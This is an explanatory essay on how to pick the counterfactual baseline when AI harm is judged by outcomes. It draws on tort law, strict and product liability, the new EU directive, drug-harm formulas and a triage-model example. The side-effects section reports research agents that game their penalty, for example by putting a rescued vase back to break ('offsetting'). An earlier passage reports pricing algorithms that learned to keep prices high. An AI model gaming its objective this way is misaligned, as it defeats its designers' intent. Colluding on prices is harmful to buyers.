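# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when AI harm is judged by outcomes alone

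## Why judging AI by outcomes needs a baseline

Outcome-based accountability means judging a system, or the company that made it, by the results it produces, without asking what anyone intended, knew or took care to avoid. A court applies it when it makes the owner of a reservoir pay for flooding the mine next door, even if he built the dam carefully. Regulators and lawyers have become interested in applying it to artificial intelligence. But results count as harmful only in comparison with something else, so someone has to choose a baseline, which is the counterfactual world, group or system with which a judge compares the actual outcomes. A counterfactual is what would have happened if one specified thing had been different.

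### Why regulators look at results

Many legal rules depend on what a person meant or knew, and a court can find little intent or knowledge in software. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) describes a chatbot that is asked to list someone's crimes and invents them. If the victim is a public figure, American defamation law requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A program has no such state of mind, so a rule that depends on intent could leave the people who use the program immune. Courts accept this requirement for human speakers because they fear deterring people from lawful speech, but a program has no freedom of speech to lose.

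Ayres and Balkin's proposed remedy stops short of outcome-based accountability. They want objective standards, which for most uses means asking whether designers and users took reasonable care. Only strict liability, which requires payment for harm regardless of care, comes close to judging by outcomes alone. They would keep it where a human doing the same thing would already face it.

Intent may still be useful for judging some AI conduct. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and it proposes factors by which courts could treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. If courts did this, baselines would matter less for finding fault but just as much for determining how much damage the conduct did.

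Inspecting the software often doesn't settle the matter either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the inner workings of general-purpose models as poorly understood and warns that tests before release do not reliably predict risk in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the long lists of numbers the company's model, Claude, computes between question and answer are hard to decode, though the tools for decoding them are improving. The code of pricing software may be easy to read and still not help. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, describes research in which simple learning programs, setting prices against one another, arrived at a tit-for-tat pattern that kept prices high. Nobody had programmed the pattern in, and an inspector reading the source code would find no intent to collude.

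Strict liability for AI companies gained support in the autumn of 2026, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). The article also reported worries that it might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposed three legal changes to make companies answer for what their systems do. Under strict liability, a company can be liable even if it was careful, but its system must still have caused the loss. This means that the loss would not have happened without the system, or with something else in its place.

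### What an outcome leaves open

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two drugs for a disease that kills half of the people who catch it. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. One patient in five dies with either drug, so death rates among the treated cannot separate the two. But the first drug kills nobody, while half of the people killed by the second, 10% of all patients, would have recovered without treatment. To see this difference, we have to consider what would have happened without treatment, and formal definitions of harm build on that idea.

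In the drug example, everyone agrees that the comparison is no treatment. With AI systems, people usually don't agree on the comparison, and choosing a different one can reverse the verdict. Suppose a service that handles 200,000 urgent cases a year uses a new AI model to advise patients on whether they need urgent care. The model misses 3 of every 1,000 urgent cases, where a miss is an urgent case in which the patient stays at home.

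| Baseline | Misses per 1,000 urgent cases | Effect of the new model, per 1,000 | Effect over a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice service | 7 | prevents 4 | prevents 800 |
| Nurse phone line | 4 | prevents 1 | prevents 200 |
| Last year's AI model | 2 | adds 1 | adds 200 |

The new model has 600 misses a year in every row. Depending on the baseline, its maker could truthfully say it prevented 800 misses, and a critic could truthfully say it added 200.

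Which row to use depends on the decision being made, so more data would not settle the choice. A health ministry deciding whether to fund any advice service needs the first row. If it already runs the nurse line and wants to close it, it needs the second. A hospital that already uses last year's model and is deciding whether to accept the update needs the third, and for that hospital the update is a change for the worse unless it brings some other benefit.

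### Kinds of baseline

The broadest comparison is with a world that has no AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this comparison for dangers such as cyberattacks. It first estimates the risk without large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. It then estimates how much risk the models add. This method is poorly suited to dangers that come from the AI itself because, according to the paper, scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.

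A second possible baseline is people doing the same task. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through an example in which AI helps to evaluate tenders (companies' bids for a contract). There is no answer key for which bid should win, so the paper compares human evaluators working with AI against human evaluators working with each other. Over 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with AI. The paper interprets this as no worse and slightly better, though "no worse" is the safer conclusion. Consistency is also only a proxy for quality, since two evaluators can agree and both be wrong.

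A legal argument also supports comparing AI with humans. Ayres and Balkin hold that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human agent. On that view, the AI must meet at least the human standard.

Sometimes the right baseline keeps the AI system and changes only how its owner behaves. In a suit over a badly tested product, the alternative may be the same product, properly tested. In a case about pricing software, economists try to estimate the price that competing sellers would have charged. Lawful or competitive conduct is a much narrower baseline than a world without AI, because it excludes from the count all the harm that the system would have done even if its owner had behaved that way.

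Developers often compare a new model with an earlier one, or with a rival's existing model, and call the difference marginal risk. These comparisons are fairly easy to make, since developers can run the same test on both systems on the same day. The results also depend heavily on how good the other model was, so a mediocre product looks safe when compared with a careless rival's.

The natural baseline depends on the question, even within one field. In medicine, Richens and colleagues suggest comparing with a placebo to judge the harm a drug does, and with standard clinical practice to judge the harm of a negligent decision.

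### Baseline, margin and absolute ceiling

People who think they disagree about a baseline may instead disagree about the margin, which is how much worse than the baseline an outcome may be before it counts as a breach. Or they may disagree about the absolute ceiling, which is a limit on harm that applies regardless of the baseline.

American air-pollution law separates the baseline, the allowed increase and the absolute limit. The U.S. Code's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration of Air Quality*, a part of the Clean Air Act that protects air that is still fairly clean, allows a fixed increase over an area's baseline concentration of a pollutant. For sulphur dioxide, averaged over a year, the allowed increase is 2 micrograms per cubic metre in places such as large national parks, 20 in the middle class of areas and 40 in the most permissive class. No area may exceed the national air-quality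 standards. Two towns with the same baseline can therefore have different allowed increases, and a town that starts out dirty can reach the national limit with most of its allowed increase unused.

Drug regulators expect the choice of margin to have its own justification. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers test whether a new drug is at worst slightly less effective than an existing one, and the margin defines how much less effective it can be. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency tells researchers to set the margin beforehand. It strongly discourages changing the margin later, because researchers could hardly prove that the results had not influenced them.

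In the agency's example, earlier trials put the old drug's advantage over placebo between 10 and 16 points. If the old drug still works as well as it did in those trials, a margin of 4 points preserves at least 60% of its benefit, based on the cautious figure of 10. Meeting that margin is good evidence that the new drug beats a placebo. The agency insists on a separate medical judgment about whether a loss of 4 points is acceptable, because a large benefit from the old drug does not make a large loss acceptable.

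The same separation works for the invented triage service. Suppose a regulator uses the nurse line, which misses 4 cases per 1,000, as the baseline, allows a margin of 1 and sets a ceiling of 6. The new model misses 3 and passes easily. If budget cuts raised the nurse line's misses to 8, a model that missed 9 would pass the comparison and fail only because of the ceiling. If the regulator instead uses last year's model as the baseline, the new model just passes with a margin of 1 but fails with a margin of 0, so two officials who agree on the baseline can still reach opposite verdicts if they choose different margins.

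A ceiling on misses is not enough on its own. A ceiling of 2 per 1,000 would ban the new model even in a district where the only alternative is no service, which would mean 7 misses per 1,000.

### One event or a rate over many

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Waymo's estimate, based on a model the company calls peer-reviewed, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

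The result depends on what counts as "the same situation". Waymo's comparison appears to start when the child steps out, with the imagined human already driving at 17 mph. Federal safety regulators started from an earlier point. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that double-parked cars and a crossing guard were nearby, and that the investigators expected to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times. If the baseline is a driver who would have slowed to 10 mph on seeing the double-parked cars, the Waymo car may look worse. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry into the probable cause.

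The investigators' conclusions about that morning will not establish how often Waymo's cars hit pedestrians compared with human drivers on similar streets. Comparing those rates requires a different kind of evidence. Courts make this distinction in cases about toxic substances. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for American judges, separates general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused a particular person's disease). Epidemiology addresses the general question. The manual's current edition, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), likewise describes epidemiologists as studying whether exposure in a population is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs.

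The triage figures compare overall miss rates, but they don't show whether the model makes any particular patient worse off. The new model misses 3 urgent cases per 1,000 and the nurses miss 4, but these may be different patients. If the model's 3 are all among the nurses' 4, nobody is worse off with the model. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the model misses 3 patients the nurses would have caught and catches 4 they would have missed. The rates are the same either way. A regulator deciding whether to license the model can often act on the rates alone, but a family suing over one missed case also needs to know whether a nurse would have caught it.

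Rates also vary by chance, so the worse model could easily look better in a single batch of 1,000 urgent cases. Distinguishing 3 misses per 1,000 from the 7 with no service takes roughly 4,900 urgent cases on each side, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions (with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Distinguishing 3 from last year's 2 takes about 39,000, and from the nurses' 4 about 55,000. The choice of baseline therefore also determines how much evidence the judge will need, and a small service may never collect enough to use the baseline it would prefer.

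### The order of the task

It helps to settle the purpose of the judgment before choosing a baseline. Compensating a victim, licensing a product and fining a company call for different comparisons, and people who pick a baseline before settling the purpose tend to pick whichever one they have data for. The purpose then guides the choice of alternative, which could be no AI, a nurse, a lawful version of the same conduct, or another model.

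The next step is to measure the alternative as carefully as the AI system. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial poorly able to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Careless measurement therefore favours the weaker product when the test is whether it is "not much worse" than the other. The baseline then needs protection, because the company being judged gains whenever the alternative looks worse than it was.

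The last step is to write down the baseline with its numbers. The text of the Clean Air Act includes a baseline, a margin and a ceiling, but Stensvaag (2006) found that officials ran the programme for its first 30 years in a way that avoided ever establishing the baseline concentrations.

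## Choosing the alternative action to compare with

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm also relies on a baseline. Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

The phrase "without it" is ambiguous, because a doctor who had not prescribed one drug might have prescribed another or sent the patient home. Richens and colleagues therefore require the judge to name a default action to imagine in place of the real one.

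### The formula for expected harm

Their formula for the expected harm of an action is:

h(a, x) = average of max(0, U(ā, x, Y′) − U(a, x, Y))

Here a is the action taken and ā is the default action. The letter x stands for background facts that the action cannot change, such as the patient's age. Y is the outcome that follows the real action, and Y′ is the outcome the same patient would have had under the default. The utility U is a number for how well off the patient is. The max sets the difference in utility to zero unless the default would have been better for the patient, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. The average covers everything that remains uncertain once x is known. Swapping the two utilities gives the expected benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

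The two drugs from the previous section illustrate the formula. Drug A either cures the patient or does nothing, and drug B either cures or kills. In the example from Richens and colleagues, patients vary in three independent traits. Half are robust and recover untreated, 40% are resistant to drug A, and 20% have a fatal allergy to drug B. Survival counts as 1, death as 0, and the default action is no treatment.

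A patient on drug A dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which is true of 20% of patients (0.4 × 0.5). All of them would have died without treatment. On drug B the allergic 20% die, and half of those were robust, so they would have survived without treatment.

| Share of all patients | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Die | 20% | 20% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
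| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

The 10% for drug B comes from assuming that the traits are independent. If only robust patients had the allergy, the drug's harm would be 20%, and if no robust patient had it, the harm would be zero. A clinical trial would show the same death rates in all three cases and for drug A, 20% with the drug and 50% without. We can say that drug A's harm is zero only because we know that it does nothing when it fails, so anyone who uses the formula needs to know how a treatment works as well as how many people die.

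### Doing nothing, standard practice, or what the person had a right to

The choice of default can change the measured harm even when the accused person's action stays the same. Suppose a patient with this disease dies untreated. If a bystander with no duty of care left her untreated, Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default. The bystander's action matches that default, so the harm is zero. If a doctor left her untreated when the guidelines called for drug A, the default is drug A. It would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the expected harm is 0.6 of a life.

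A clear weakness of using standard practice as the default is that following it can never count as harm. Suppose the guidelines call for drug B, the doctor follows them, and an allergic patient dies. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm, because the action and the default are the same. If the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0.5, since half of the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment. Richens and colleagues answer that choosing a default for comparison doesn't imply moral approval of it, and they would use no treatment as the default here. That is a fair answer, but a judge who wants to know whether standard practice itself is harmful has to compare it with a different default.

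The simple account counts some failures to benefit as harms. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had given them, yet few people would say that she harmed him. Taking "no gift" as the default gives the right answer. But if Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default should be that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. Here the best default is what Bob had a right to. However, someone must settle his rights before making the comparison, and in many disputes people disagree about those rights.

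### When someone else would have done it anyway

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Philosophers call this preemption, and none of the three defaults handles it. Whether the default is doing nothing, obeying the law or respecting Bob's rights, Alice leaves the clubs alone and Eve takes them. Bob ends up without clubs either way, so the formula gives zero harm.

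Richens and colleagues avoid this by holding Eve's actual conduct fixed. Eve took nothing, so if Alice had also taken nothing, Bob would have kept his clubs, and Alice has therefore harmed him. But they do not hold other people's conduct fixed in every case. In one example, a thief takes $1 from a man, which stops another thief from taking his $2. In another, a woman painlessly shoots a captive because his captor is about to torture him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues judge that the thief harmed her victim and that the shot, overall, did not harm the captive. To reach both verdicts, they hold the other thief's conduct fixed but let the torturer act.

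A judge has to choose both the default action and what else may change in the comparison. When an AI company argues that a rival would have released the same model anyway, it is asking the judge to include the rival's release in the comparison.

Harms that depend on who comes to exist are even harder to assess. Suppose a fertility clinic uses an AI system to choose between embryos, and the system picks one that grows into a child with a painful inherited disease. The child cannot say she would have been better off if the clinic had chosen differently, because a different child would then exist in her place. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Changing the default doesn't help, because the formula requires a utility for this child in the imagined world, where she doesn't exist.

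One response is to drop the comparison with an alternative. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that causing someone pain, disease or disability harms them whatever the alternative was. Richens and colleagues object that her account doesn't explain how to establish what caused the disease, and that it misses losses by people who remain well off, such as a lottery winner who loses half the prize to a thief. A regulator can avoid the original problem by comparing disease rates between children born from embryos the system chose and children born from embryos that embryologists chose, since no child has to appear in both groups. This comparison could justify withdrawing the system, but it wouldn't identify anyone to compensate.

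### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the normal expectation in the situation. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- Her actual utility is below the default.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused her actual outcome rather than a better one.

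To test for causation, the judge replaces the actual action with the alternative and may hold any other facts at their actual values. This handles preemption directly, because the judge may hold fixed that Eve took nothing and so find that Alice's theft caused Bob's loss. "Strict harm" also requires that the alternative would have left the person at least as well off when everything else is free to change in response.

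The main example from Beckers and colleagues is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The system's standard gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but the collision is 8 seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured him much more severely. On that comparison, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but they use their definition to show that it depends on whether an alert was a real option. If the definition relied on a default action instead, the two sides would have the same argument over which default to use.

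The two approaches differ more sharply on the drugs. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes a cured patient as the default and includes the other drug among the alternatives. Drug A now harms 16% of patients, because drug B would have saved four in five of the 20% who die on drug A. Drug B harms all of the 20% who die on it. Drug A would have saved most of these patients (16% of all patients). The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, but they count as harmed because drug B killed them before the disease could. The gap between the two drugs' harm rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4.

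Richens and colleagues reply that doctors usually call a drug harmful only if it is worse than no treatment. If drug A merely works less well than drug B for some patients, doctors call it less effective for them. That seems right for a drug's label. Richens and colleagues accept that the stricter comparison, with drug B, may suit a doctor who can tell in advance which drug will work for which patient.

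They also offer a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. The soldier dies either way, because one enemy sharpshooter will kill him if the officer tries to rescue him and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. But a judge using the rival definition is allowed to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Letting the judge hold any fact fixed means that the thief counts as having done harm, but so do people who could have changed nothing. Under either definition, someone must still judge which facts to hold fixed.

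### Baselines for AI agents that avoid side effects

Programmers face the same choice when they train an AI agent to do a task without disturbing its surroundings. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied agents in small grid-shaped worlds. At each step, the agent earns a reward for its task, minus a penalty for how much the world differs from a baseline. They compared three baselines, each of which can teach the agent behavior its designers did not want.

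**Starting state.** The penalty measures how much the world differs from its state when the agent started. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. A regulator who compares accident figures before and after a product launch uses this kind of baseline, and so holds the developer responsible for everything else that changed in between.

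With an inaction baseline, the penalty measures the difference from a world in which the agent never acted. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 1 point for taking it off. In the inaction world, the vase breaks. If the agent loses 0.1 points for every step on which its world differs from that one, the penalties for keeping the vase intact cancel the reward within ten steps. The agent scores higher if it collects the point, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

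**Stepwise inaction.** The penalty measures the difference from a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action. The penalty for rescuing the vase applies only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But this baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by simulating both worlds forward with the agent idle and comparing what happens.

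Even the corrected version assumes that doing nothing is a sensible default, which is doubtful for a machine already in motion. For a car at motorway speed, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, so ordinary driving would count as constantly preventing a crash. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), explains that the baseline represents what happens by default, which is not necessarily safe, and leaves the choice of baseline to future work.

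A regulator also can't tell which baseline an AI system uses by watching the system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that behaviour alone does not reveal how much harm a system attributes to its own decisions. To find out which baseline the developer built in, the regulator will need the design documents.

### Objections to measuring harm this way

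The main objection is that nobody can observe counterfactual harm, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and only one of her two possible outcomes occurs. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that even a perfect trial usually gives only a range for the share of patients harmed, such as 0 to 20% for drug B. As an alternative, they describe "interventionist harm", which a trial can measure directly. It occurs when a patient gets a treatment with a worse expected outcome than the other option for people with the same known characteristics.

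They also warn that policies designed to avoid counterfactual harm will, in general, let more people die. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting an extra penalty for harm from expected utility, so that harm weighs more than benefit. Drug B's benefit is 40% and its harm is 10%. If it is the only drug available, a doctor who weighs harm five times as heavily as benefit will refuse to use it, and 50 patients in every 100 will die instead of 20. Beckers and colleagues similarly object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Both objections are sound against a heavy penalty on harm, but a doctor who weighs harm less than four times as heavily as benefit will still prescribe drug B.

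Harm can sometimes be avoided with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their formula to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to trial data. Lowering the dose from the most effective level cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the improvement in symptoms by only 2%. The 90% figure relies on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which could not be checked with the trial data.

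They also give an example of how an AI system can go wrong by ignoring the source of a loss. An assistant manages Alice's investment and can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises all variation in her return never makes the trade. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats market swings as effects of its own actions. An assistant that penalises only harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces her expected return, and it makes the trade if the penalty is high enough. They then prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on outcomes will lead to needless harm after some change in circumstances. The proof assumes their definition of harm, so it will not persuade someone who rejects that definition.

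The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defended the counterfactual approach with an example of a danger that, they argued, only this approach could detect. In a trial, an imaginary treatment lowered men's death rate by 28 percentage points. But when they combined the trial data with records of men who had chosen for themselves whether to take it, the data implied that 21% of men would die if treated and live if not. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reanalysed the same numbers by grouping the men according to what they would have chosen. The treatment raised the death rate by 70 points among the roughly 30% of men who would have declined it and lowered the rate by 70 points among the rest.

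Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. Whenever such data establish that a treatment harms some people in the counterfactual sense, they also establish that it worsens the average outcome, either overall or in one of those two groups. The two approaches can still disagree about how much harm there is and how much weight to give it. But a regulator who only wants to know whether the data prove harm can look for groups that do worse under the treatment, without taking a position on outcomes nobody can observe.

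### Matching the default to the purpose

A judge can choose a default in four steps:

1. State what the judgment is for.
2. Name the default as a specific action that a specific person or company could have taken on a specific date.
3. Decide whose conduct may change in response and whose stays as it was.
4. Repeat the comparison with the next most plausible default, and report both results if the verdict changes.

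The table gives a starting point for steps 2 and 3.

| Purpose | Default action | Other people's conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation | Giving the victim what she had a right to | Hold other wrongdoers' conduct as it was |
| Permission to deploy | Whatever will happen if the regulator refuses | Let everyone respond |
| Deterrence | The lawful version of the same conduct | Hold other wrongdoers' conduct as it was |
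| Monitoring | Continuing to run the system as approved | Use the same conditions for both |

The triage model from the previous section misses 3 urgent cases in every 1,000. If a hospital promised patients a service as good as the nurse line, a family seeking compensation should compare the model's advice with what a nurse would have told the patient. A regulator deciding whether to permit the model should compare it with what patients would do without the model. If they would turn to an unapproved chatbot, the baseline should include that chatbot, even if its maker is breaking the law.

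Letting other wrongdoers act in the baseline would defeat deterrence. If two companies were each about to release the same badly tested model, each could use the other's planned release as an excuse, and neither would have a reason to test. The lawful default for each is to release the model after proper testing, while the other company's conduct stays as it was.

Monitoring needs to compare the updated system with the approved version on the same cases, because outside conditions change. Suppose a flu wave makes urgent cases harder to recognise and misses rise from 3 to 5 per 1,000. A comparison with the month of approval would wrongly attribute the rise to the latest update. If the approved version also misses 5 per 1,000 of the current cases, the update did not cause the rise.

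## Setting the baseline in a tort case

A tort case is a lawsuit in which an injured person seeks compensation for a wrong such as negligence (carelessness) or assault. In a negligence case, the court uses three baselines. It decides whether the defendant breached a duty by comparing the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. It decides causation by considering whether the injury would have occurred without the breach, which is called the but-for test. It sets damages by comparing the victim's position with what it would have been without the breach.

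A dispute about an airline chatbot illustrates all three. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days after travelling. He bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused the discount because passengers had to request it before they flew. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled in his favour. A reasonable airline would have made sure the chatbot gave the right deadline. Moffatt would then presumably have applied in time, so his loss is the difference between the two fares. If the baseline is instead a chatbot that gave no answer, he might have paid full price anyway, in which case the wrong answer cost him nothing. Correct advice is the better baseline here, because the airline's fault was in what the chatbot told him.

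The reasonable person is an average, and courts make little allowance for people who fall below it. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) cites *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837 in which the defendant asked to be judged by his own below-average intelligence, but the court held him to ordinary prudence. A driver with slow reflexes is likewise held to the ordinary standard today. Negligence therefore already works much like outcome-based accountability for people who can't meet that standard even when they do their best.

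The but-for test removes only the breach. Suppose a driver doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone hits a child. The court imagines the same driver on the same street at 30 mph. If the child would have suffered the same injury, the speeding did not cause it, even though the child would be unhurt if the driver had stayed at home. Courts make an exception when two wrongs happen together and either alone would have caused the injury, since otherwise both wrongdoers would escape liability.

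### What changes under strict liability

Strict liability removes the comparison with a reasonable person and keeps the other two comparisons. The owner of the flooded mine in the earlier example must still prove that the water came from the reservoir, and can recover no more than the mine would have been worth without the flood. If heavy rain would have flooded the mine that week anyway, the reservoir's owner has a defence that doesn't depend on how careful they were.

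American courts extended strict liability to manufactured goods in the middle of the 20th century. As Lawfare recounts, Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that mass production had ended the close relationship between producer and consumer, and that the public could no longer see or understand how factories made things. Under the resulting rule, courts usually ignore how much care the manufacturer took (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). The victim must still prove that the product was defective, which requires comparing it with something else.

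| Type of claim | Baseline for fault or defect | What the but-for test removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | A reasonable person's conduct | The careless act |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | None | The activity |
| Product liability | A safer design, or the safety people expect | The defect |

In an AI case, the baseline depends on which liability rule applies. If the law treated running an AI system as a dangerous activity, the but-for test would compare the victim's injury with a world in which the system was not running. Under product liability, the comparison would be with a world in which the system was running without its defect.

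### Comparing a product with a safer design

A design defect affects every copy of a product, while a manufacturing defect affects only the copies that were made incorrectly. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that in 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law strongly influence judges, moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test that resembles negligence. Under this test, the victim usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost.

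The comparison of costs follows a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) that American judges also use for negligence. A precaution is reasonable if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the injury it would prevent and L is the size of the loss.

The hypothetical triage model misses 3 of every 1,000 urgent cases, or 600 of 200,000 a year. Suppose a patient's lawyer proposes a version that would transfer the caller to a nurse whenever the model is unsure and would miss 2.5 per 1,000.

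- It would prevent 100 misses a year. If a miss does $40,000 of harm on average, the benefit is $4 million.
- The extra nurses would cost $2.5 million, and longer waits for other callers would do $0.5 million of harm.

The alternative costs $3 million and prevents $4 million of harm, so the original design is defective. If a miss does only $25,000 of harm on average, the alternative prevents only $2.5 million of harm, and the original design is not defective. The company can't defend the original design by showing that it prevents 800 misses a year compared with no service, because the alternative would prevent 900.

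A patient who proves the defect must still prove that it caused her injury. The alternative would have caught at least 100 of the 600 patients the model missed, but it might also have missed her. In that case, the defect did not cause her injury, and she recovers nothing.

Proposing an alternative design is harder for a large AI model than for a ladder. Retraining a model to fix one fault can change its answers to unrelated questions, so a victim without access to the model can hardly show what the alternative would have done or cost. The legal scholar Peck predicts that the requirement to prove an alternative design will not last long, because of over-the-air updates, hidden capabilities and hacking. He would instead hold manufacturers to reasonable consumer expectations.

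### The safety that people expect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for obvious malfunctions. If the triage model tells a man with crushing chest pain to go to sleep, jurors can see that the product failed without hearing from an engineer. The test gives little guidance on whether 3 misses per 1,000 is too many, because few patients have any expectation about the miss rate.

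The test is also weak when the danger is obvious. According to a review in Jotwell, critics object that consumers who can see a danger are on notice of it, even if there was no good reason for the product to be that dangerous. Most American courts now combine the two tests, according to the casebook *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, and weigh risks and benefits to decide what safety consumers can fairly expect.

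Developers add guardrails to AI systems to block dangerous output. The law professor Mark Geistfeld would judge a guardrail by whether it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. If the baseline were instead what the developer intended, every guardrail failure would be a defect, and a company that installs guardrails could face more liability than one that doesn't. Geistfeld (2026) calls this a "perfection tax" in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*.

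That removes the tax, but it gives the developer some influence over its own baseline, since a more pessimistic warning lowers what consumers expect. Courts would have to scrutinize which warnings count as "adequate". A warning also does little for bystanders, who never see it.

### The new European rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It expressly covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability to keep learning after release.

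Under the directive, a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one is already on the market or arrives later. In the triage example, last year's model missed 2 cases per 1,000 and the new model misses 3, but that difference alone would not make the new model defective. The rule applies only when the better product is the "sole reason", so a patient's lawyer can still use the older model as evidence of the safety that patients were entitled to expect.

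The baseline also depends on the date at which the product is judged. Courts normally assess a product as of its release, but if the manufacturer keeps control of it, they assess it as of when that control ends. Being able to supply software updates counts as control. A company that runs its model online therefore can't keep relying on the standards of the launch date, and it remains liable for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

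The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
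- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely gets the benefit of a presumption on that point.

The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defence. The directive therefore does not judge by outcomes alone. The presumptions help victims most when nobody can establish what would have happened without the defect, because victims can then win cases they would otherwise have lost.

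### Which standard of care for AI

Scholars disagree about whether courts should compare an AI system with a person, with other AI systems or with neither. Abbott begins with three accidents at a building site. In the first, a crane operator misjudges the drop-off point and lets a steel frame fall on a passer-by. In the second, the crane tips over in normal use. In the third, a computer running an unmanned crane makes the same mistake as the operator. The law treats the computer's mistake as a product defect, like the tipping crane, but Abbott argues that it is more like the operator's mistake, because the computer has taken over a person's job.

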